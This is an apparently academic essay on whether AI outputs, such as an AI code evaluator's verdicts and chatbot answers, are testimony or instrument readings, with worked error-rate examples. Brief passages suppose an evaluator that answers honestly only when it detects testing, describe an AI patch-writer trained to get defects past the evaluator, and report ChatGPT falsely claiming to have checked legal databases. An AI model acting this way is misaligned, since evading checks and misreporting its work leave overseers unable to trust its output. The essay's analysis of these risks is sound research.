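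Like the lead sample, the reviewer's patch was something nobody had written about, but an important difference is that she gives the evaluator the code itself. If she introduces a bug, the evaluator's input changes and its verdict may change too. The evaluator has no such access to what happens when the code runs, unless the developers connect it to a system that can run it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* therefore assesses the whole arrangement of a model with its tools and checkers. A model that writes a function, runs it and revises it after a failed test has a way of finding new errors that a model answering in one attempt lacks, even if that model's answer happens to work. When a model is tested and corrected in this way, it is only one component of the instrument, and most of the measurement may come from the test.

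The philosopher Fintan Mallory calls language models "stochastic measuring devices". "Stochastic" means that chance affects the output, as it does when a model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. A device like this can still be useful, because people can repeat a measurement and combine the results. If an evaluator checking a patch were wrong 10% of the time, and its errors were independent, a majority of five verdicts would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the evaluator misunderstands the specification, it will probably misunderstand it all five times. Repeating the question gives the reviewer a very good estimate of what the evaluator tends to output, but this is evidence about the patch only to the extent that the evaluator's verdicts depend on whether the patch meets the specification.

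*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* cites Saxena's *Assertion without a Speaker* (2026) for the option of classifying beliefs from language models as instrument-based. It also quotes Saxena's observation that nothing attaches "the address of a ground" to a model's output, and uses the phrase to argue that an error rate describes a class of outputs without showing what supports a particular one. The reading on Sam's thermometer has an address in this sense because it comes from his daughter's temperature at that moment. A chatbot's sentence about lead might come from a relevant measurement that someone once reported or from the usual style of laboratory reports, and Sam couldn't tell which by looking at it.

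### Pritchard on trusting people and objects

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that people should trust generative AI neither as they trust other people nor as they trust devices. Like Miranda Fricker, he distinguishes trusting a person from merely relying on them. For example, a client might rely on a careless tax adviser without trusting him, because she knows that his boss checks his work.

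Pritchard's minimal condition for trusting an informant is that she presents what she believes to be true. He applies it to Lackey's creationist teacher, who teaches evolution without believing it. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, but he thinks a pupil who later discovered her disbelief would feel betrayed. Pritchard thinks generative AI can't even be a candidate for this kind of trust. It has learned to mimic human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve what it presents. This makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He attributes users' trust to the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, in which humanlike output leads people to assume humanlike thought behind it.

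Pritchard is too quick to say that these systems could never meet the belief condition. Mendozza and Søgaard's probing results give some reason to think that large models have states that track the truth and affect their output. He would need to explain why those states aren't beliefs. His conclusion may still be right, because belief is only a minimal condition. Someone could hold that trusting an informant also requires her to answer to others for what she says, and could exclude current models on that ground without settling whether they believe anything.

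### The parachute that opens 99% of the time

The second half concerns trusting AI as an object. Pritchard accepts that generative AI is reliable in the sense that its output is very likely to be accurate, but he objects that its accuracy isn't safe. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. Someone watching television in a penthouse is safe from a fatal fall, but someone hanging from its balcony is not, even if he never loses his grip.

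Pritchard illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw. It is reliable because it will probably open, but unsafe because the flaw means it could easily have failed on any jump, including those on which it opened. He thinks that nobody should trust it, and that skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily end up without a parachute that opens.

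The example doesn't separate safety from probability very well. A 1% chance of death is a good reason not to jump, whatever causes it. A reserve parachute also improves the odds. If each parachute fails on 1% of jumps, independently of the other, both will fail on only one jump in 10,000. Someone who cares only about probability would therefore make the same choices as Pritchard.

Pritchard's lottery example is better. Suppose someone concludes that her ticket has lost only because the odds against it were so long. She is almost certainly right, and may be less likely to be wrong than if she had checked a newspaper, since newspapers occasionally misprint numbers. Yet most people would say that she doesn't know the ticket has lost until she has seen the result. Pritchard says you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds. He explains this by safety, which is whether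 a belief could easily have been wrong. The ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, which could easily have happened, but a respected newspaper takes care to print the right result, so it could not easily have been wrong.

Pritchard then argues that generative AI could easily have been wrong even when it is right. Models invent facts and sources, and usually retract them at once when a user points them out. He takes this as a sign that the system was indifferent to the truth, rather than confused or trying to deceive anyone, and that its answers were meeting some standard other than accuracy. He adds that tiny differences in pixels can lead an image-recognition system to describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to people. Since he also holds that knowledge requires safety, he concludes that nobody can come to know something simply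 by trusting generative AI.

### Whether the argument reaches a narrow evaluator

Pritchard writes about generative AI in general and doesn't discuss an evaluator with one task and a measured error rate. Indifference to the truth can't be what makes such an evaluator unsafe, because thermometers are indifferent to the truth too. A thermometer's accuracy is safe when its mechanism wouldn't easily produce a wrong reading within its range. Whether the evaluator's accuracy is safe also depends on its mechanism, and on whether small changes in the case would produce a wrong verdict.

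Pritchard's example of the two pictures suggests how to find out. Developers can rename a patch's variables or reorder lines whose order makes no difference, and see whether the verdict changes. If a trivial change turns "pass" into "fail" for a working patch, the original "pass" was correct but fragile. Developers should also make small changes that do break the code, since an evaluator that passes everything would also keep its verdict under trivial changes. Unlike a single accuracy figure, these tests sample the nearby cases in which the evaluator might have gone wrong.

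Suppose two evaluators are each wrong in 3% of their approvals. The first wrongly approves only code that runs several tasks at once. The second's errors follow no known pattern, and its verdicts often change when developers rename a variable. If the reviewer's patch runs only one task, the first evaluator's approval may well be safe and the second's probably isn't, despite their equal error rates. So Pritchard is right that a high probability of success isn't enough for safety. But his argument doesn't show that the first evaluator is unsafe on single-task patches, and a reviewer who knows where its errors occur can send the other patches to a colleague. She would be applying the condition that a user can tell when a case is out of range.

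This reply depends on how one describes the reviewer's method. Philosophers usually ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief. "Believing whatever the evaluator returns" is unsafe even with the first evaluator, but "believing its approvals of patches that run one task" may be safe. The narrower description is legitimate if the reviewer sorts patches that way before relying on the verdict. If she doesn't, she was only lucky that this patch ran one task.

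The argument is stronger against a reviewer who knows only the overall error rate. She is in much the same position as the ticket-holder who knows only the odds. On Pritchard's view, she doesn't know that the patch works, although she may know that it very probably does. That can be a good enough reason to merge a patch into a hobby project, where a mistake is easy to undo, but it would be a poor reason to tell a hospital that the patch works.

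Some philosophers would say that an unsafe belief can still be knowledge. *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019) describes two kinds of situation in which a hearer's belief is unsafe but intuitively counts as knowledge. If that is right, the fragility of AI outputs doesn't by itself prevent people from learning from them. The reviewer would still have reason to care about this fragility, because she wants the patch to work whether or not she counts as knowing that it will.

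Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI if they have independent support for what it produces. The reviewer can get that support by running the patch's tests, provided the tests don't go wrong for the same reasons as the evaluator. If the evaluator also wrote the tests, a single misreading of the specification could lead it to approve a broken patch and write tests that the patch passes. A second language model offers less dependable support, since it may have learned the same mistakes as the evaluator.

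## Proposals that AI outputs are neither testimony nor readings

A chatbot's four paragraphs about an encryption library fit neither standard category well. Nobody has shown that the chatbot intends to inform the reviewer or can answer to her for what it writes, and its paragraphs have no fixed scale or stated range. Some philosophers propose a new category for such outputs, while others describe what people do with them. A practical way to judge these proposals is to see whether the reviewer can learn anything from them about her patch that she couldn't learn from the standard categories.

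### Quasi-testimony

Freiman and Miller developed their notion of quasi-testimony from the idea that a machine can assert something only if it is capable of insincerity. Bernard Williams thought machines were not, because a machine whose output doesn't match its inner state has merely broken down. Philip Nickel replied that designers can deliberately program a machine to produce falsehoods. For instance, a caller may hear an automatic message that he is third in the queue only because the designers think this will stop him from hanging up. Freiman and Miller accept that machines can be insincere in this way, but think requiring the capacity for insincerity excludes too much, including the airport loudspeaker.

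On their definition, a machine's output is quasi-testimony if it is linguistic, if the makers designed the machine so that people would experience its output much as they experience testimony, and if the output conforms to an epistemic norm (a standard for how good a speaker's grounds must be) like the one for human testimony in the same context. The date stamp on a photograph counts, because people immediately take it as a statement of when someone took the picture. A heart monitor's trace doesn't count, because it isn't linguistic.

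The reference to context helps the reviewer work out what to expect of the evaluator. In her company, a colleague who approves a patch should have read all of it. If the evaluator's makers present its verdicts in the same form as a colleague's, she can reasonably expect it to process the whole patch too. Freiman and Miller call this attitude "quasi-trust", because she holds the evaluator to a standard rather than only predicting from its record that it will be right. If she discovers that it ignores everything after the first 500 lines, she has a complaint against the makers even if its record is good. On Goldberg's later view of instruments, users can also expect manufacturers to follow norms, but quasi-testimony adds that the norm comes from the job as people do it.

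This definition wrongly rules out bad quasi-testimony. A careless colleague who approves a patch without reading it has still testified, though badly. But if quasi-testimony has to conform to the norm, an evaluator that breaks the norm hasn't given any. The reviewer would then have to find out whether the evaluator was any good before she could classify its verdict. Freiman and Miller could avoid this by requiring only that the norm apply to the output, even if the output breaks it.

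They gave four reasons for the prefix "quasi". Machines don't make playful assertions, they follow scripts and can't leave the context their programmers planned for, they make different errors from people, and they have no moral worth. Their example of a scripted machine was Google Duplex, a 2018 system that could book a restaurant table by phone but probably couldn't answer an unrelated question. They expected the differences to last as long as these machines were digital devices running code, although they granted that they might turn out to be wrong.

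Language models are digital devices running code, but they have no script and can go from discussing a patch to employment law to a joke about either. Playfulness and dependence on a script therefore no longer separate machines from people. Machines and people still differ somewhat in the errors they make. Freiman and Miller mention a payment system that charged a man $81 billion for a tank of petrol, which no human cashier would do. A current model would probably notice that the bill was wrong, but models still make mistakes that people rarely make, such as inventing a source and retracting it as soon as a user objects. Whether models have moral worth is a separate dispute with little bearing on whether to believe a verdict about code. Freiman and Miller said that unscripted, playful machines would force them to rethink the notion of quasi-testimony. Their definition can stand because it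 doesn't mention scripts or jokes, but they now have weaker grounds for distinguishing quasi-testimony from testimony.

### Technology-based belief and AI-testimony

Freiman rejects both standard categories for beliefs that people get from conversational AI. He argues that accounts of instruments deal with whether a gauge is reliable and whether the user perceives it correctly, but neglect the content of what it conveys. A philosopher could analyse the green light on a phone charger this way without discussing the proposition "the battery is full". Accounts of testimony deal with propositions, but they usually assume that a testifier has intentions, can be assessed as a responsible agent, and can be an object of trust. Freiman thinks technology meets none of these conditions. He therefore proposes the category of technology-based belief, which is belief in a proposition that a non-human source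 has delivered in natural language.

Christopher Green thinks no new category is necessary. He argues that a belief based on a machine's words can have the same content and epistemic status as one based on a person's words, draw on the same abilities in the hearer, and feel the same to her, so both beliefs are testimony-based. Freiman replies that this would mean crediting machines with intentions and responsibility. But Green's argument is about the hearer, and someone could accept it without crediting the machine with either. Freiman has a better reply to the suggestion that a chatbot's output is group testimony from everyone who wrote its training text. Those people didn't intend to testify to the chatbot's users, and treating them as the source would obscure the responsibility of the company that built the chatbot.

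The boundary of Freiman's category of technology-based beliefs seems arbitrary in the patch case. An evaluator could display either the word "pass" or a green light, and the reviewer would learn the same thing with the same chance of error, but only the word would give her a technology-based belief. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, also complains that nobody has worked out when technology-based beliefs are justified. Without such an account, to call the reviewer's belief technology-based is only to say that a machine gave the verdict in words, which she already knew.

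Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, is more specific. He sets three conditions for an output to be AI-testimony:

1. The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
2. An AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. The user experiences the output much as she would experience a person's testimony.

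Freiman's concept doesn't cover a defibrillator's recorded instructions, because a person composed them, or a brother's text message read aloud by a phone, because that is the brother's own testimony. It does cover the answer a virtual assistant gives after looking up how many Covid vaccine doses people have received, since no human composed that answer or decided to send it. Freiman wants the concept to leave existing theories of testimony unchanged. Questions about intention, trust and responsibility then concern the people and institutions behind the AI, although he leaves open how to divide responsibility among them.

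The patch verdict meets all three conditions, but this doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to believe it. Under Freiman's full definition, a person gains knowledge of a proposition by AI-testimony if the conditions hold and the proposition is true. He doesn't mention reliability. Suppose an evaluator approves every patch and 80% of patches happen to work. On a literal reading of the definition, the reviewer would gain knowledge from four approvals out of five, although the evaluator can't tell a working patch from a broken one. Freiman probably meant only to identify a way people can gain knowledge. If he added a reliability condition, it would largely determine whether the reviewer gains knowledge, and instruments already have to meet such a condition.

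Ian Bell objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that the condition about human involvement also excludes too much. He imagines a student who gives an essay question to several language models and submits the response she likes best. Her professor realises that a model wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media from it. This looks like a good example of AI-testimony, but it may not qualify because the student chose the response. The same would be true if a colleague ran the evaluator three times and forwarded one verdict to the reviewer.

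### Taking an output at face value

Iizuka starts from how users interpret an instrument's readings. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes that it is about 1:55, so Iizuka thinks a reading can justify a belief even though, as Freiman and Miller point out, no instrument is perfectly accurate. In his view, an instrument has to be stable but doesn't have to be accurate. A clock that is always ten minutes fast can give knowledge of the time, but one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast can't. He shares Freiman's worry that theories of instruments don't cover propositions expressed in language.

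He objects to the testimony category because chatbots may lack what a testifier needs, and because the category covers only people who believe exactly what they are told. Chatbot users often believe something other than what the chatbot tells them. Iizuka found that when ChatGPT translated epistemology into Japanese, it often rendered "defeat" with a word that means losing. A user who knows this can substitute the correct term. People occasionally treat human testimony this way too. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares before the crash of 1929 because a shoeshine boy had told him to buy stocks.

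Iizuka proposes two categories to replace the standard ones. A user forms a belief by regarding the source as a testifier if she takes its output at face value, and by regarding it as an instrument if she infers something different from the output. Suppose the reviewer notices that the evaluator returns "safe" whenever a patch passes its tests, even if the patch has security holes. When it returns "safe" for her patch, she can conclude only that the patch passes its tests, and this belief may be justified although the verdict is often false. Correcting for a known bias is an ordinary part of measurement, but Iizuka's approach encourages her to look for patterns in the evaluator's mistakes as well as count them.

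For users who do take outputs at face value, Iizuka offers a simple model of how well they can filter out errors. If *a* is the proportion of the AI's outputs that are true, and *b* is the probability that the user correctly recognises an output as true or false, the probability that an output she believes is true is:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

This comes to about 93% for an AI that is right 60% of the time and a user who judges correctly 90% of the time. But the reviewer relies on the evaluator because she has no time to check the patch. If she can do no better than chance, *b* is 50% and the formula gives 60%, the same as the AI's accuracy. Iizuka also warns that people who can spot human errors may not recognise the signs of an AI's errors.

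He expects critics to say that people rarely infer something other than what they are told. He replies that drawing such inferences is much easier with chatbots. It would be disrespectful to treat a person's statements as mere symptoms, and rude to ask a person the same question in ten slightly different ways. Users can do both with a chatbot, and millions of them can share what they learn about its quirks.

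That is convincing about how often it happens, but taking someone's words at face value is different from regarding them as a testifier. If a colleague who always understates things describes a patch as "slightly fragile", a reviewer might conclude that it is badly broken. She hasn't taken his words at face value, but she is still relying on him to tell her about the patch. Yet Iizuka's taxonomy would class her as regarding him as an instrument.

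### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that on most theories of meaning, chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, because chatbots lack the required intentions, don't follow conventions, and may not have the right causal connection to the world. Yet people read the outputs as sentences and learn from them. To reconcile these claims, he proposes that users engage in make-believe, in which the outputs are meaningful and a fictional character produces them.

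He borrows the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who calls an object a prop if its real features determine what players should imagine. A banana can be a prop for a dagger in a play, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot so that they can find the town. Mallory thinks people use calculators this way. A calculator doesn't know any numerals, but users treat the marks it produces as answers to questions and learn arithmetic from them because they reliably match the correct results. Friends can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but nothing makes its letters match the facts.

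Mallory supports this by reinterpreting a famous story about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a simple program could cause delusional thinking. Mallory points out that if she had believed ELIZA was a person, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies and might not want a colleague to watch.

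On Mallory's view, the reviewer imagines that a careful engineer has read her patch. She can learn about the patch only if the outputs reliably match the facts, and Mallory doesn't give a general account of when they do. He wants to connect chatbots with the study of scientific instruments, so the reviewer still needs an error rate. But his theory helps explain how she could fail to notice that her record is out of date. He notes that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, remained the same character while Apple changed the software behind it. If the evaluator's developers replace the model, the engineer she imagines may likewise seem unchanged.

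Mallory concedes that some users are deluded, such as people who argue with a bot online because they think it is human. But the reviewer might read "safe to merge" in its ordinary sense without being deluded or pretending, and without having any view about what produced it. If models inherit the meanings of their words from human speakers, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, she would also be reading it correctly. So the argument for make-believe depends heavily on the disputed claim that the outputs are meaningless.

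### Modelling AIs as testifiers

Bell doubts that new concepts help much with the questions people have about AI. A reviewer whose two evaluators disagree wants to know which to believe, and defining AI-testimony more precisely won't help her decide. Bell suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. Investigators would work out what is reasonable with a human source and then apply the answer to the AI.

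He takes his conditions for doing this from Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. The human and the AI must have similar observable features. In the human case, those features must cause or otherwise determine what the investigators are interested in, such as whether people should defer to the source. There must also be no known difference that would prevent the features from having the same effect in the AI.

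Bell finds this kind of reasoning in Amber Ross's work on opaque AI systems, whose workings nobody can explain. Ross starts from John Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert, one of which is that the layperson hasn't done the expert's reasoning herself. Applied directly to opaque AI, this condition would let people defer only if no person or transparent program had already done the AI's task. Bell points out that they could then defer on an easy task that nobody had bothered to do. Ross's version instead refers to the scale at which the AI will do the task. The example shows that investigators have to keep adjusting the comparison. The reviewer could adjust hers by imagining a colleague who has read every programming forum but has never run any code and forgets each conversation. She would probably want somebody else to run the tests before she merged a patch on his word.

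Critics may object that the method works only for easy questions. Comparing an evaluator with a person can't show which kinds of fine-tuning make its verdicts trustworthy, because people don't go through fine-tuning. Bell answers that any model has a limited range of uses, and that his can still clarify what role an AI is playing.

A more serious problem is that investigators must already know which differences matter. Bell holds that the choice between competing experts depends on consensus, track record and bias, and that the differences he lists between AIs and people don't affect this. But his list includes training data, and consensus among evaluators trained on the same data is weaker evidence. A reviewer who treated three such evaluators like three colleagues would give their agreement too much weight.

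### Inherited testimony

Another proposal is that models' outputs are unusual because of their history. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* holds that models inherit the products of testimony without a testifier's standing. It uses the term "derivative answerability" for outputs that still benefit from the corrections people made to the original claims. One could also speak of derivative testimony, meaning words that are accurate because of people who once testified, although nobody is testifying now.

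It isn't enough for an output to derive from human writing. A model trained on propaganda also learned from people, but party discipline and their audience's reactions corrected those people. The paper also distinguishes inherited corrections from live ones, in which a new error can still change the output. Tests that detect faulty code can correct a model during training, but the finished model keeps only the effects of those corrections.

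This distinction lets the reviewer divide a verdict into parts. Suppose the evaluator rejects her patch because it passes users' input to a function that doesn't limit its length. Programmers have claimed, disputed and confirmed for years that the function is unsafe, so that part of the explanation may be derivative testimony. Nobody has checked whether this patch passes users' input to the function, but she can find out by searching the code for the function's name. The standard categories don't suggest this division, because a testifier would be responsible for both claims and an error rate for verdicts would cover both.

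She usually can't tell whether the relevant corrections survived training, and a common misconception about the function would look just as authoritative. The paper predicts that models working from text alone will do best on subjects with a lot of stable writing, but presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

### New sources and users' attitudes

Suppose two reviewers get the same verdict from the same evaluator. One believes it word for word, and the other corrects for a bias she has noticed. Iizuka would put their beliefs in different categories, and Mallory could find that one reviewer is playing a game of make-believe and the other is deluded. So both proposals classify users' attitudes rather than the evaluator, though Mallory also relies on the claim that the outputs are literally meaningless. Bell's method doesn't classify the evaluator either, since it is advice to investigators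 about how to reason.

Quasi-testimony, technology-based belief and derivative testimony do name kinds of source. Whether the verdict falls into one of these categories depends on how developers designed or trained the evaluator and on the form of its output, so the answer is the same for both reviewers. AI-testimony is a mixed case because one of its conditions concerns the user's experience. If one reviewer discusses the patch with the evaluator in a chat window and the other sees only a green tick on a dashboard, the first may receive AI-testimony and the second may not.

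The two kinds of proposal need different evidence. A claim that AI outputs come from a new kind of source requires evidence about how the systems work or where their outputs come from, while a claim about make-believe requires evidence about users. The reviewer can draw better conclusions from a verdict by changing how she regards the evaluator, but this does not affect how often the evaluator is wrong.

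## How the answer changes what to check and when to withdraw trust

The reviewer has to decide what to check about the evaluator before she merges patches on its approval, and what should make her stop relying on it. People have well-established habits for both decisions, but the habits differ between witnesses and instruments.

| | If the verdict is testimony | If the verdict is a reading |
|---|---|---|
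| Starting point | Trust by default, or only trust that the speaker has earned (philosophers disagree) | No trust by default |
| What to check beforehand | Whether the speaker is competent, sincere and free of an interest in the answer | Whether someone has calibrated the device, and over what range of cases |
| What casts doubt on one verdict | Another witness contradicts it | The case is out of range, or a better test disagrees |
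| What casts doubt on the source | The speaker lied, hid an interest or spoke beyond their competence | The device has drifted or malfunctioned, or someone has tampered with it |
| What restores trust | A good explanation and a better record | Repair and recalibration |

### What to check beforehand

If the verdict is testimony, a reductionist reviewer has to investigate the evaluator before trusting it, while an anti-reductionist doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the reductionist's reasons for thinking the speaker reliable can't themselves rest ultimately on testimony. A vendor's claim that its evaluator is 97% accurate wouldn't be enough unless the reviewer had a reason from her own experience to believe the vendor. Her own record of which approved patches crashed would count as evidence that doesn't rest on testimony.

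Either kind of reviewer would lose confidence in a colleague who turned out to know nothing about encryption, or whose bonus depended on the release. She can test the AI evaluator's competence much as she would test the colleague's. Its sincerity is harder to test, because nobody has shown that it holds a belief about a particular patch that its verdict could reflect. The evaluator may have no interest in the outcome, but the company that sells it may also sell the AI that wrote the patch.

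Under the instrument view, a user has to do more at the start. Keith Lehrer, as Freiman summarises him, separates devices that help our senses, such as reading glasses, from those that provide information we couldn't otherwise get, such as microscopes. To learn from a microscope, someone has to accept that the device and the theory behind it are trustworthy, and be able to answer objections. Freiman complains that Lehrer doesn't settle how much the user must know about how the device works. On a strict interpretation, nobody could learn anything from a language model, since even its developers can't explain most of what happens inside it. It is more reasonable to require that the reviewer can answer the objections a colleague would actually raise. If he asks how she knows that the evaluator can handle database code, she should be able to point to a test on database code.

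A user needn't run every test herself if, as Goldberg came to think, she is entitled to expect that the makers have done their share of the testing. His *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017) adds that users are also entitled to expect to be told about any change that affects how they use the instrument.

It is reasonable to expect a thermometer to work the same way from one use to the next, but less reasonable to expect this of a chatbot. Magnus (2025) points out in *On trusting chatbots* that engineers may retrain or adjust a chatbot between uses, even between major updates. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the engineers may have removed only that mistake. A reviewer who uses an AI evaluator and can't count on being told about changes could check for drift herself by running the same fifty patches, whose defects she already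 knows, through it every Monday.

### What should end trust

Some defeaters, such as a crash when a colleague runs the patch, work the same way on both views. With others, how far the doubt spreads depends on which view is right.

Suppose the evaluator approves a patch that leaks passwords. If this was an error, the reviewer can stop relying on the evaluator for similar patches and keep using it for the rest, as she might keep a kitchen scale that is inaccurate only below ten grams. If a colleague had knowingly approved the leak, she would doubt everything else he had approved. An insincere evaluator would be an even bigger problem, because it might give honest verdicts only when it could tell that someone was testing it. Its measured error rate would then be a poor guide to its verdicts on real patches. Calibration assumes that a device works the same way whether or not anyone is checking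 it, which is a safe assumption about thermometers. But someone who classifies the evaluator as an instrument may never think to test that assumption.

A malfunction can also leave no sign the user could notice. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. Philosophers usually say that her belief about the time is true and justified but isn't knowledge. Goldberg thinks it may not even be justified. If people have a practice of winding and checking clocks, she is entitled to expect that somebody has done so, and their failure can defeat her justification. By the same reasoning, if the reviewer's company is supposed to retest the evaluator after each update and forgets, her belief in its verdicts may lose its justification even though nothing has changed from her point of view. This result is surprising, and some philosophers will reject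 it. The company could still help her by displaying the date of the last test beside each verdict.

*Caveat Usor*, a conference abstract, recommends a compromise between trust and suspicion. It uses C. Thi Nguyen's idea that trust can be an unquestioning attitude, so that someone who trusts a system on some subject has stopped questioning its outputs on that subject. It recommends that users combine this attitude with vigilance, a disposition to suspend it when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance doesn't include searching for such signs, because anyone searching for them isn't trusting the system.

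Watching for signs of trouble works well with people and many machines, which often give some warning. A tired colleague writes shorter comments, and a failing engine rattles. But *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that AI systems lack such markers of failure. An evaluator's wrong "pass" looks exactly like a correct one, so a vigilant reviewer may have nothing to respond to. Somebody has to search for errors, and a company could assign one engineer to do this so that the reviewers can trust the evaluator between checks.

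Lange also argues that a user should add a highly reliable AI's output to her own reasons rather than let it replace them, partly so that she stays engaged and keeps her skills. If the patch changes the login code and its author joined last week, the reviewer should still consider both facts after the evaluator approves it. But she has to be careful not to count them twice. If the evaluator is already stricter with login code, its approval partly reflects that fact.

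### When the work is optimised to pass

A company's programmers submit 1,000 patches, of which 100 are defective. In tests, the evaluator has passed 5% of defective patches and 90% of sound ones. It should therefore pass about 5 defective patches and 810 sound ones, and the proportion of passed patches that are defective is:

5 / 815 ≈ 0.6%

The company reduces its defect rate from 10% to 0.6% by merging only the patches that pass, but somebody has to recheck 90 sound patches.

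Now suppose that whoever wrote the patches has optimised them to win approval. For example, developers might have trained the AI that wrote them by rewarding it whenever the evaluator passed its code, and it might have learned which defects the evaluator misses. If 40% of the defective patches now pass, and 90% of the sound ones still do, the proportion becomes:

40 / 850 ≈ 4.7%

Approved patches are now nearly eight times as likely to be defective, although nobody has changed the evaluator. The reviewer would hardly notice, because the share of patches the evaluator passes has risen only from 81.5% to 85%.

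People can produce a similar result without training anything. A programmer could make trivial changes to a defective patch and resubmit it until it passes. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the patch will pass within ten attempts about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If programmers resubmit their sound patches too, nearly all of those will pass, and about 4.3% of the approved patches will be defective.

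The witness column in the table has no good entry for this case, because the evaluator hasn't lied, has no interest in the outcome, and is as competent as ever on the sort of patch in its tests. It is more like a thermometer that a child holds against a radiator to get a day off school. The thermometer works, but its reading is no longer a good sign of whether the child is ill, and a parent who inspected only the thermometer would find nothing wrong. For the same reason, the reviewer needs to know how the patches were written and how many times each one was submitted, and the developers should measure the evaluator's error rate on patches that someone has tried to get past it.

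### Two witnesses or one instrument read twice

The company could buy a second evaluator with the original error rates and merge only the patches that both pass. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that when the first evaluator gets a patch wrong, the second is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. The proportion of defective patches among those that both pass is then:

(100 × 0.05²) / (100 × 0.05² + 900 × 0.9²) = 0.25 / 729.25 ≈ 0.03%

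If the two evaluators make independent errors, about one in 2,900 of the patches that both pass is defective. If they make identical errors, they pass the same 815 patches, including the same 5 defective ones, and the rate stays at 0.6%. Partly shared errors can give a rate in between. For example, if the second evaluator passes 2 of the 5 defective patches and 780 of the 810 sound ones, the rate is about 0.26%, more than seven times the rate for independent errors.

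A second evaluator can help a great deal with optimised patches if they haven't also been optimised against it. If it still passes only 5% of the 40 defective patches that got past the first evaluator, and 90% of the sound ones, then 731 patches pass both and 2 of them, about 0.27%, are defective. If it shares all the first evaluator's weaknesses, the defect rate stays at 4.7%.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem with human experts. In a 2001 paper on which experts to trust, Goldman argued that a novice shouldn't simply count how many experts are on each side of a disagreement. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting is often a bad idea, but denies Goldman's general principle about experts who aren't independent. The case of evaluators suggests why a strict principle would be too strong. Suppose the second evaluator sees the first one's verdict and copies it unless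 it finds an obvious bug. Its errors aren't independent of the first one's, but its agreement still shows that it found no obvious bug.

Zach Barnett proposes asking whether we should have expected the experts to agree. If anyone could have predicted with certainty that two or even twenty experts would reach the same conclusion, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than the opinion of one. For example, if two evaluators make identical errors, the reviewer can be certain that the second will pass any patch the first has passed, so she learns nothing from the second verdict.

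Two independent evaluators with these error rates would agree on about 83% of the patches because both are usually right, so frequent agreement doesn't show that two evaluators share their errors. To find out, the reviewer would have to take far more than five defective patches that the first evaluator passed and see what share of them the second one also passes. A share near 5% would suggest independence, while one near 100% would mean that the second evaluator adds almost nothing.

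The two verdicts therefore don't count as two independent witnesses just because they came from different products. If both products use the same underlying model, comparing their verdicts is more like reading one instrument twice, which can reveal random errors but not a fault that affects both readings. Human witnesses may not be independent either, for example if one has read the other's statement. The classification mostly affects what the reviewer assumes before she measures anything. People tend to treat two witnesses as independent unless they suspect collusion, whereas an engineer with two gauges from the same factory will wonder whether they share a fault. When evaluators were trained on much the same text, it is safer to start with the engineer's assumption that they may share a fault.

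### Magnus on trusting chatbots

A reviewer without test results may fall back on the ways people usually judge what they read online. Magnus examines five of them and argues that they work badly for chatbots.

One way to decide whether to trust a claim is to rely on an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one, because it produces text without regard to whether it is true. Telling it to answer truthfully only adds words to the prompt. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

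People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the facts while learning to talk about a subject. Magnus argues that this inference fails for chatbots, because their developers train them to reproduce the style of experts whether or not the content is right.

Checking whether a claim is plausible is more useful, but only for rejecting it. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. ChatGPT answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see that the last two names must be wrong. But a plausible answer isn't enough reason to believe a chatbot, because chatbots may present guesses and facts in the same way.

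A more careful user might ask about things she already knows, and trust the source on the rest if it gets those right. This is reasonable with a person, whose reliability is unlikely to end exactly where her own knowledge does. Magnus found that the same check could mislead users of ChatGPT. When asked directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, ChatGPT answered that it had no information. But when first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it could give a good answer and then produce several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. The early questions made the chatbot look reliable and also made the false answer more likely.

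The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, for the reason just discussed. Checking a chatbot against traditional sources works better, but then it's unclear why one would need the chatbot.

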